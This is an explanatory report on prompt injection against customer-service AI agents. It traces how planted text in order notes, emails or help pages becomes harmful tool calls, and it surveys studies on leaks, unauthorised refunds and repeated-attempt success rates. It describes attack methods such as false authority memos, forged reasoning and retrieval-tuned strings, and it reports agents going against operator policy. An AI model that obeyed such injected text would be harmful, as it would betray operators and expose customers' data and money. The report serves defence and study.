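# Prompt injection attacks that partially succeed against customer-service AI agents

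## Customer-service agents and prompt injection: the basic concepts

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a business's customers and can use tools to act for the business, for example by looking up an order, paying a refund or changing account details. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. Prompt injection is text that someone writes to make such an agent act against the operator's instructions. Many injections succeed only partially, meaning they change what the agent says or does without achieving the attacker's whole goal.

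Access to tools turns prompt injection from a nuisance into a security problem. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) writes that a successful attack on an assistant that only writes text produces an embarrassing answer, while one on an agent with a logged-in session and a payment method makes the agent take an action.

### The parts of an agent

For example, Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an open-source support and returns agent that Google built on its Gemini model. The agent reads a customer's return request, writes a short Python script to calculate the restocking deduction, records the approved refund in a database and sends the customer a confirmation.

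A fictional online shop has an agent that can look up orders, refund an order up to $100, change the contact email on an account, send messages, and escalate a case to staff. Before the model produces any output, the shop's software assembles the text it will read, called the context. The context starts with the operator's instructions, which include the returns policy and the rules for escalation. Next come descriptions of the tools, the conversation with the customer so far, and any help pages or order records the software has fetched.

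The model then runs in a loop. At each step, it receives the task, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier actions, and produces either a reply in ordinary language or a tool call (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *The Claws in Plain Sight*). A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its values, such as "refund order 123". Ordinary software, not the model, parses the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

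Suppose a customer named Maya writes that the lamp in order 123 arrived broken. The model first outputs a request to look up order 123. The software fetches the record and adds all of it to the context, including the item, the price of $40, the delivery date and whatever anyone has typed into the order's note field. The context now contains both the returns policy and the record, and the model outputs a request to refund $40. The software issues the refund and adds the result to the context as text, and the model writes to Maya that the money is on its way. Nobody on the shop's staff has reviewed any of these steps, because the shop bought the agent to avoid that work.

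### Direct and indirect injection

The shop lets anyone with an order number and postcode leave a delivery note without logging in. An outsider has left a note on Maya's order instructing the agent to change the contact email on her account to an address the outsider controls, and then to send her order details there. Maya has never seen the note. When she asks about her lamp, the lookup brings the note into the agent's context, a few lines below the operator's returns policy.

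This is an indirect injection, in which the attacker places the text in content that the agent reads later, such as an email, an order note or a help page. In a direct injection, the person talking to the agent types the text into the conversation. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and classified the ways to deliver it. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the text where the system will later retrieve it, as with Maya's order note. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the system, for instance in an email that a model will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks a user into entering the text, perhaps by hiding it in something the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. User-driven delivery doesn't fit either definition neatly, since an innocent customer enters words that an outsider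 wrote.

Attackers who plant text on public web pages often hide it. Rijo lists white text on a white background and zero-width characters among the methods. An attacker who writes in an order note may not need to hide anything, because no human reads the note if the agent handles the case alone.

Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether a user's own attack counts. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to cases in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, puts malicious instructions into the conversation. Dong and colleagues use a wider definition that includes attacks typed by the customer. The narrower definition suits a personal assistant, which works for the person typing, but a shop's agent works for the shop, and the customer is an outside party. The wider definition is therefore more useful to an operator.

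### Where the name comes from, and why there is no cure

On 11 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which a line in the text GPT-3 was asked to translate made the model print a taunt instead of a translation. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to retrieved content.

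Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the command language SQL. A carelessly written program builds its SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a username can make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

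Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but in an April 2023 update he called this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that the analogy is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database treats commands and data differently by design, whereas a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or mark off untrusted passages, but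 David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have picked the wrong use for a language model.

OpenAI came to much the same view that month, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The admission deserves some weight because OpenAI sells agents and has a commercial interest in saying otherwise.

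Neither statement means that injections usually work. David C's argument implies that no model setting can guarantee that Maya's order note will be harmless, but it doesn't establish how often the note would succeed.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop comparing prompt injection to SQL injection and think of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

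Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. For convenience, the compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

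Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to state which it was using for a given write. He found that no line of code was faulty. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wanted output in the billing file would then have to supply a capability for that file, which an ordinary user would not have.

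Maya's case works the same way. The outsider isn't allowed to change her contact email, but the agent is, because customers often ask for such changes. If the note leads the model to output the tool call, the account software may check only whether the agent has permission to change email addresses, which it does.

The agent is in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler, which kept its two jobs apart internally. One piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the user's output, and the compiler lacked only a way to indicate to the operating system which was which. A language model has no such separation, because the returns policy and the outsider's note feed into the same prediction. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that engineers can repair the classical kind but can only reduce how likely a language model is to be confused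 and how much damage results. He says the operator should gauge the possible damage by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

### Jailbreaks, lies and haggling

Prompt injections and jailbreaks are different, although people often use the terms as synonyms. A jailbreak gets a model past the safety rules of its developer, the company that trained it, such as the rule against helping someone make a weapon. A prompt injection targets the instructions of whoever built the application. For example, an attacker might get a shop's agent to issue a $400 refund that breaks the shop's rules but not the developer's safety rules.

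Sources disagree on how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. Willison (2024) treats them as distinct in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application to combine a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. OWASP, which publishes a widely used ranking of security risks in language-model applications, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*.

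The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is partly about terminology, but Willison thinks it matters in practice. He writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who take injection to mean jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they don't see why a model that embarrasses its vendor with a recipe for napalm should be their problem. A shop that reasons this way will leave its refund tool exposed. However, a single conversation can involve both. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes how users got Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to depart from its retail instructions and, among other things, list places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

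Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from ordinary dishonesty. An injection is an attempt to replace or override the operator's rules. A customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived leaves those rules in force, and the agent correctly applies the returns policy to a situation that does not exist. Haggling is more innocent still, because the customer only asks for a discount and the operator's rules determine whether the agent may give one.

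But a customer might write that a supervisor has already approved the refund and that the agent need only process it. The customer is lying about a fact and also trying to invoke an authority that outranks the policy. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of deception to manipulate people. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, is an email that reads like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorization to retrieve and submit employee data. The attack worked half the time in testing with one user request.

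Dong and colleagues tested the same maneuver in a more controlled setting. They gave models a harmless task (preparing a product offer), a synthetic customer profile and a policy on which profile fields the models could use. They then added a memo that left the task unchanged but falsely stated that it required protected fields such as age and income. In 40 of the 90 sessions whose policy restricted those fields, the models put protected values into the tool call anyway. The calls went to a local recorder, so no data reached an outside service. Still, the result indicates that a false statement about what a task requires can work as an injection even if it doesn't look like a command.

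OpenAI compares the AI agent to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the worker rules, expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway, and uses other systems to limit what any one worker can give away. For the operator, then, it may matter little whether a message counts as a lie or an injection, but who wrote it matters much more.

### Two attackers

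One kind of attacker is a customer who wants an undeserved benefit. In the demonstration that Help Net Security describes, a customer with a $149 order tells Google's agent to refund $10,000. The customer also tells it to run code that would expose the server's environment variables, the settings where software often keeps its secret keys. The company bears the loss. This attacker sees every reply and can rephrase after each refusal, but usually uses an account that the company can identify.

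The other kind of attacker is an outsider who targets another customer or the company, and doesn't need to open the chat. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* mentions malicious text tricking a lookup agent into sending out raw customer records instead of a summary. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that outsiders have also hidden payment instructions on public websites for AI agents that visit them. Maya's order note is an example of this kind of attack. The person in the conversation is honest and doesn't know that an attack is under way.

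A defence that stops one of these attackers can be useless against the other. Suppose the shop's software shows the customer any new email address and asks for confirmation before changing it. Maya would refuse an address she didn't recognise, but a customer seeking an undeserved refund would say yes to a similar question. The $100 refund limit caps what a dishonest customer can take from one order, but it doesn't protect Maya's email address, which can be changed without a refund. A login check that lets only the account holder change the email address keeps dishonest customers out of other people's accounts. The outsider's instruction still passes that check, because the session really is Maya's.

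The route of an injection is not enough to identify who sent it. A dishonest customer can type a direct injection into the chat, or leave an injection in a note on their own order and then ask the agent to look up the order.

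## How text in a ticket or chat becomes a tool call

The outsider's note on Maya's order has no effect while it sits in the shop's database. For the outsider to take over her account, the note has to reach the agent's context and change the model's output, and that output has to get past the software between the model and the account records. A stage is a step that an attack must pass to reach its goal, and an attack can fail at any stage.

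### From the order note to the account record

The outsider types the note into the delivery form, and the form's software saves it in the order record. No model is involved yet, so an ordinary restriction on the form can stop the attack. If the shop replaced the free-text box with a menu of delivery options, the outsider couldn't enter the note. A login requirement would also stop this outsider, but not a dishonest customer adding a note to their own order.

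Next, the agent has to fetch the record, as it does when Maya asks about her lamp. The attack fails here if Maya never contacts the shop, or if the lookup tool returns only the item, price and delivery date.

A lookup by order number is more dependable for an attacker than a search of the help pages, because the lookup returns exactly one record, while in a search the planted text competes with every genuine page. Many systems search by converting the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returning the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted malicious texts in 11 public document collections, one for each question they tested, and checked whether the text appeared among the top five results. A plain injection never did. When the researchers added a short string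 to make the text more similar to the expected question, it appeared nearly every time in most collections. The attack worked less well in collections with many relevant documents, and a string tuned for one embedding model was often less effective on another. Retrieval therefore stops a careless attacker, but it is a weak obstacle to one who can guess what customers will ask and which embedding model the shop uses.

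The software then adds the record to the context, with markers showing that the text came from a tool. A developer can still drop the note field at this point or cut it to a few words. Position may matter too. According to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), untrusted text at the very end of the context is the most likely to take over the model's output. An agent's loop normally puts the newest tool result last, so Maya's order record lands there.

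When the model runs, only its output shows whether the note worked as an instruction. Training can make the model less likely to follow the note, but a model that can identify an attack may still carry it out. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, neither a leading model today, could often recognise injections when asked directly but still acted on malicious instructions while using tools.

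The output must also be a usable call. The model has to pick the tool that changes contact emails and supply the right arguments, which are the values the tool needs, in this case Maya's account number and the outsider's address. The shop's software parses the request, and a missing value or an invented tool name ends the attack. When Dong and colleagues asked five models for a tool call in a set format, 11 of the 120 responses contained no arguments that their software could recover.

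The account software receives the parsed request and changes the email address, because the agent's credentials allow it. This step is the last chance to prevent the change, and a rule enforced here by ordinary software applies whatever the model has read. For instance, the tool could refuse to run without a code sent to Maya's old address.

The software then adds a line to the context confirming the new address, and the model runs again. The outsider also wanted Maya's order details, which takes another tool call, so the note has to influence the model twice. If the model goes back to Maya's broken lamp problem instead, the attack has partially succeeded, because the address has changed but the order details have not been sent.

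Some attacks last for several steps. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built 479 successful indirect injections against two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in eight kinds of work, including order handling. They kept only attacks with at least two causally connected steps; 237 had three and 180 had four or more. In 387 cases the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Because the researchers selected the attacks for success, these numbers don't measure how often an attempt gets that far.

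### Who can write to the context

A direct injection skips storage and retrieval because the customer's message goes straight into the context. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes the delivery of an injection from the injected text. This distinction is useful to a defender because the same text can still arrive by another route after one is closed. If the shop removes its delivery-note field, for example, the outsider can put the same sentence in an email.

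| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone who opens a conversation, and anyone whose text a customer pastes in | At once |
| Email | Anyone who knows the support address | When the message becomes a ticket |
| Attachments | The sender, or whoever made a document that the sender forwards | When software extracts the text |
| Order fields, such as a name or gift message | The buyer, and sometimes a courier or a visitor without an account | When a tool looks up the order |
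| Payment fields, such as a transfer reference | The payer and the payment company | When a tool looks up or makes a payment |
| Help-page comments | Any member of the public whom the site allows to post | When a search returns the page |
| Earlier turns and saved memory | The customer, and anyone whose text the agent has already read | At every later step, or in a later session |

A support desk has to accept chats and emails from strangers to do its job. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, lists chatbots, support endpoints and phone lines among the places where someone can inject text on demand. Willison likewise points out that if an agent can read a mailbox, an attacker can send it text by emailing that mailbox.

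Gift messages and bank transfer references are free text, but they are easier to overlook because staff think of order and payment fields as records. The model receives them inside an official-looking record, next to the price and the delivery date.

Attackers already hide instructions on live websites, according to *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report lists user-written text, metadata and comments as typical hiding places, and customer-support bots among the systems that routinely read web content. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and finding planted text does not show that an agent obeyed it. In the report's most prominent case, an attempt to get a scam advertisement past an automated reviewer, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed system.

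The software sends the conversation back to the model at each step, so a sentence from the start of a chat may still be in the context twenty messages later. If the agent saves notes about customers, the text can remain after the chat ends. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes attacks in which malicious content from one session enters the agent's memory or configuration and influences a later session. Stored email can have the same effect. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) cites Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024 that arrived by email and persisted in the email database from which the assistant retrieved text.

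### Why the model mixes instructions with data

David C's argument that a model only ever predicts the next token applies to all of these channels. The shop's software converts the returns policy, Maya's question and the outsider's note into tokens and joins them in one sequence. It also inserts role markers, which label each stretch as coming from the operator (the system role), the user, a tool, or the model itself. Developers train models to give the operator's text priority over the user's and to treat text from tools only as information. However, the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the way it has learned to respond to them.

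Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role markers can have little effect on how a model represents text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's internal activity. The training data was neutral web passages, each wrapped in every kind of role marker in turn, so the probes could learn only the trace that a marker leaves. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' messages in tool markers. In four models, the probes still rated the messages as user text, with an average probability between 76% and 88%, while the average for tool text never exceeded 20%. A model therefore represents a sentence that reads like a customer's request much like a real request, even when the sentence comes from an order note.

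The probes also predicted whether an agent would follow an injected command. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for one command, to send a private file to an outside server, and hid the framed commands in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest.

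That is a correlation, and some framings might raise both numbers for another reason. A further experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers added fake reasoning in the model's own style to harmful requests, and the models complied 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded the reasoning to remove that style but keep the argument, compliance fell to 10%.

Markers and training still have some effect. In another test, a plain fake user command hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues think the models resisted because they had memorised what common attacks look like, in which case unfamiliar wording would succeed more often. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised success to between 56% and 70%. The probe results come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the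 size of the effect in the largest commercial models is unknown.

The probes also showed that the later a token came in the operator's instructions, the less strongly it registered as system text. Inserting extra system markers made no difference. A refund limit at the end of a long policy may therefore influence the agent less than one in the first paragraph.

Even a model that correctly identified the source of every sentence could be misled, because an agent has to act on data, such as the order record that helps determine whether Maya gets her $40. *ALIBI* (2026) exploits this against language models that inspect suspicious programs. The attacker's text plausibly but falsely describes the program as a legitimate security component, without telling the model to ignore anything. The model follows its operator's instructions and still reaches the wrong conclusion. A customer-service agent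 is vulnerable to the same attack whenever a stranger can write something that the agent will accept as a fact about an order.

### Three effects on tools

Dong and colleagues distinguish three ways an injection can affect an agent's use of tools. It can change which tool the model selects, which arguments it supplies, or how it interprets a result.

The note on Maya's order causes the agent to call the wrong tool. She asked about a lamp, and the agent changed an email address. Software has a fair chance of catching this because nothing Maya wrote concerns her email.

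Wrong arguments are harder to catch than a call to the wrong tool. Suppose Maya asks for a copy of her receipt, and the note leads the model to send it to the outsider's address. She did ask for a message to be sent, so a log that lists only tool names would look normal. Ying and colleagues include a separate check that compares the recipient and other arguments with what the user specified.

A model can misread a tool result, for example by mistaking an attacker's claim for a report from the payment system. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to reconcile refunds against orders, payments and returns. Without an attack, it issued two approved refunds and flagged another order as already refunded. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund included an added claim that the earlier refund on the flagged order had bounced and never reached the customer. The agent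 compared the order, amount and payee with genuine records, then paid out a further $3,612.59 and listed the payment in its report as a correction.

The agent checked the order, amount and payee, which made the false claim look better supported than it was. The attacker could get all of these details right, and none of them showed whether the earlier refund had bounced. Because the agent misread the result, it issued an unauthorised refund a few steps later. Anyone who looked only at that call would have seen an ordinary refund with matching details.

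### Private data in a valid tool call

The August 2026 experiment by Dong and colleagues tested which values from a customer profile would end up in a tool call's arguments. The researchers crossed six levels of pressure with four levels of policy. The lowest pressure level had only empty fields where profile data could go, with no memo. At the highest, a false memo in the name of a compliance lead claimed to override other instructions. Five models each ran all 24 combinations once, for 120 sessions in total. A session counted as a leak if the customer's age, gender, income bracket or occupation appeared in the arguments.

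| Policy shown to the model | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| General rule to minimise data | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Ban on using the four fields without authorisation | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Ban tied to purpose and destination, and ranked above any memo | 8 of 30 (27%) |

In the 60 sessions with leaks, the models exposed an average of 3.25 of the four fields. Stricter wording helped some models much more than others. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18.

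Across all policies, leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is low partly because only 14 of its 24 responses contained arguments that the software could read, and the other ten could not count as leaks. Its five leaks were 36% of the readable responses.

The models' text around a tool call was a poor guide to what they put in the call. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, but a keyword search of all their responses found no mention of exceptions to the policy. A shop that reviews only its agent's messages to customers could miss such leaks.

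The researchers also tested whether a protected value could influence a call without appearing in it. They varied only the customer's income across 60 calls by the two DeepSeek models, and the product tier in the arguments never changed.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the memo. One session in six had no memo, and the paper breaks down the leaks by policy and model but not by level of pressure. Some of the leaks may come from models filling in every empty field. The 20 leaks with no visible restriction are a different kind of failure, since nobody had told the model to withhold anything. The researchers put the task, policy, profile and memo into one labelled block of text, whereas a deployed agent would often receive such a memo as a tool result with its own role marker. Each combination ran only once per model, on invented data. Despite these limits, the results give a shop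 good reason not to rely on a written ban to keep customer data out of tool calls.

### The lethal trifecta

Private data in a tool call is stolen only if it reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Simon Willison calls the three capabilities that together let an attacker steal it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid combining all three.

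A customer-service agent has the whole combination almost by definition. It reads messages from strangers, uses stored names, addresses and order histories to answer them, and sends out replies and confirmations. Willison points out that stolen information can also leave by less obvious routes than a message tool, such as a web request, an image that loads from another site or a link for the user to click.

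How an attacker gets data out depends on whether they can see the chat. A dishonest customer can read it there, so the theft is complete as soon as the agent gives out someone else's address. The outsider who wrote on Maya's order can't see her chat, so they need the agent to send the data elsewhere.

Willison says vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. The shop might let the agent send messages only to the email address on the customer's account. That rule would fail against the note on Maya's order, which instructs the agent to replace the address on her account before sending the order details. Each tool looks safe on its own, but once the agent has changed the address, it can send the details there without breaking the messaging rule.

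Willison's trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that doesn't meet its conditions can still lose a business money. The $3,612.59 refund required only a false claim in text the agent read and a tool that could issue refunds. A shop's agent that could issue refunds but had no access to private data and no way to send messages would pass the test and still be open to that attack.

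## What partial success means and why it is to be expected

The attack on Maya's order partially succeeds if the agent changes her contact email but never sends her order details. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition for agents that browse the web. Partial success covers five situations, which cause very different problems for a shop.

### Five kinds of partial success

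In the mildest case, the agent obeys the attacker but the software blocks the tool call. Suppose a customer with a $40 order persuades the agent to try to refund $400. The model calls the refund tool, which returns an error because the amount exceeds its $100 limit. The shop loses no money, but only the limit prevented the refund, because the model had stopped following the returns policy.

Other attacks have a smaller effect than the attacker wanted. Suppose the note on Maya's order tells the agent to send every order from the past month to the outsider's address. The lookup tool accepts one order number at a time, so the agent sends only Maya's order. Similarly, the customer who failed to get $400 might ask for $100 and receive it. These attacks are partial only from the attacker's point of view, because Maya loses as much privacy as she would have if the agent had sent every order.

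Sometimes an attack affects only what the agent says. The agent might recite the part of the operator's instructions that sets the refund limit, or tell a customer that a $400 refund is on its way without calling the refund tool. A customer with a screenshot of that promise will expect the shop to pay. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested only this kind of failure, using 100 attack scripts across ten areas of customer service with all tools switched off. Two language models graded the agent's first reply from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Zhang points out that in many deployments the reply itself can authorise a concession.

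The same attack can also work in some runs and fail in others. If the outsider leaves an identical note on twenty orders, the agent might change the email address on only three of the accounts. Each run either succeeded or failed, but the campaign as a whole partially succeeded, so a shop that tries the note once and sees the agent ignore it has learned very little. Studies therefore repeat each attack, but they score the results differently. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran each injection six times and reported the share of runs that succeeded. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, ran each attack three times and counted it as successful if any run worked, which makes the same agent look more vulnerable.

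In the most awkward case, the agent carries out a harmful step before refusing the rest. It changes Maya's contact email, then recognises an attack when it reaches the instruction about her order details, and declines. The conversation log ends with a refusal, which looks like good behaviour, but the account record now contains the outsider's address. The outsider may then be able to request a password reset from the shop's website and take over the account without further help from the agent. Someone still has to restore the old address, because refusing does not undo the earlier change.

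One incident can fit several of these descriptions. Researchers running an experiment write down the attacker's goal in advance, but a shop sees only the behaviour and often has to guess what the whole goal was. If a customer gets the agent to recite its refund limit and then leaves, the customer may have failed to get a refund, or may have wanted only the number. Recording what the agent did and what changed is safer for a shop than recording whether the attack "succeeded".

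### The stage model

Four stages are enough to summarise most attacks of this sort. The injected text reaches the context, the model obeys it, the model attempts the harmful tool call, and the software accepts the call. Obeying here means acting on the injected instruction in any way, including in a reply to the customer. The chance of full success is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance of passing one stage given that the attack has passed the earlier ones:

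P(full success) = P(reaches context) × P(obeyed, if it reaches the context) × P(call attempted, if obeyed) × P(call accepted, if attempted)

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier stages | Attempts remaining, out of 1,000 | Attempts that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reaches the context | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| Model obeys | 0.3 | 270 | 630 |
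| Model attempts the call | 0.5 | 135 | 135 |
| Software accepts the call | 0.2 | 27 | 108 |

The agent obeys the injection in 270 of 1,000 attempts (27%), but only 27 attempts (2.7%) fully succeed. The other 243 stop partway, so partial successes outnumber full ones nine to one. In 135 of the partial successes, the agent never attempts the harmful call, and in the other 108 the software rejects it.

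Partial successes outnumber full ones whenever an attack has less than a 50% chance of passing the remaining stages once the model follows the injected instructions. In this example, that chance is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

Halving the chance of passing any one stage halves the rate of full success, to 1.35%, but the choice of stage affects how often the agent obeys injected instructions. If the shop trains or replaces the model so that it obeys half as often, the agent obeys in 13.5% of attempts. If the shop instead tightens the refund tool to accept half as many harmful calls, the agent still obeys in 27%. Two shops could therefore report the same rate of full success even though one shop's agent obeys attackers twice as often.

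*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send a particular message to a particular address. A submission won only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences didn't flag it, and the model called the email tool with the right recipient and content. The first phase, which ended in February 2025, drew about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, the defences missed 180,000 of those, and 7,200 of the missed emails led to a tool call. The recipient was right in 6,100 of the calls and the content in 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions. The entries targeted two models from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

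The competition also shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged produced a tool call, compared with 4% of those they missed. Wording that got the model to call a tool also tended to trigger the defences. Across all the retrieved emails, 11% produced a tool call and half escaped detection. Multiplying those two rates gives an estimate of 5.6% for emails that did both, but the actual figure was 2%.

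Dividing an attack into stages can also help with detection. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) says that most detectors classify a text as malicious or harmless, and instead proposes a system that predicts which stages an attack will pass. In its tests, the later stages, which concern tool arguments, were easier to predict than the earlier ones.

A single row of stages is a simplification. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* warns that attacks may skip stages or go through them out of order. For instance, a false promise needs no tool call, and an instruction that the agent saves to its memory can return to the context weeks later. An operator using this model should draw a separate row for each harmful outcome, because an email change and a false promise pass through different checks.

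### Repeated attempts

A 2.7% chance of full success per attempt adds up when an attacker tries repeatedly. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the chance of at least one full success is 24% after 10 attempts, about 50% after 25, and about 94% after 100 (1 − (1 − 0.027)^100). Partial success comes much sooner, with a 96% chance that the agent has obeyed at least once after 10 attempts.

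An attacker who plants text doesn't have to repeat the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that one poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. If the text is in a comment on the shop's help page, the attack runs again each time a customer's question brings that page into the agent's context.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because attackers learn. Hofer and colleagues automated this learning by having one language model write injections and another score the target agent's response from 1 to 10. The first model receives the score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls the injection triggered, then tries to improve on its best candidates. The score rewards partial progress because partial successes help this kind of attacker decide what to try next, and a yes-or-no result would provide much less information.

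*MUZZLE* (2026) describes another automated attacker, whose injections achieved their whole goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for a fixed template. The comparison favours *MUZZLE* because its researchers chose goals that the attacker had already achieved at least once.

People adjust their attacks too. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on tests of 15 commercial models in which attackers could rephrase and build up context over a conversation. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from a few percent for single messages to nearly 25% for conversations. However, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better in long conversations than in single messages, and its success rate for attacks in conversations, about 8%, was the lowest of all the models.

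Defenders also react, which lowers an attacker's chances. A shop can suspend an account after several suspicious requests or delete a planted note. Between the two phases of their competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated their detectors, rewrote the assistant's instructions and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the two original models to attack. Because the organisers made so many changes at once, they can't tell which one mattered.

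The formula also fails when attempts have unequal chances, even if nobody learns or reacts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks beat that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts with the same 4.7% chance would succeed 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some targets are nearly immune and repeating an attack on them achieves little. Suppose half of all shops were immune to an attack and the other half faced a 5.4% chance per attempt. The average would still be 2.7%, but a hundred attempts on each shop would break into only about half of them.

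Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 with two types of injection, one tailored to a single task and the other meant to work across many. Their average success rates were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.7% of runs. Over four rounds of attack, however, the tailored injections broke about 14% of the tasks at least once and the general ones broke 30%. The general injections worked on more tasks but only occasionally on each, whereas the tailored ones worked fairly reliably on the few they broke.

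The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's own tests, reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Newer models have much lower success rates, but the rates still rise with repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt on Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

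The chance of a full success could therefore be higher or lower than the 94% in the example, depending on how many attempts a shop allows, which is at least partly under its control. If the invented shop suspended an account after three attempts, an attacker who couldn't open another account would have about an 8% chance of a full success.

### Why attacks stop partway

Chance is one cause of partial success. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A different pick early in a response can lead to a refusal in one run and a tool call in another, even when the context is identical. An operator can reduce this randomness, but an attack that works would then tend to work every time.

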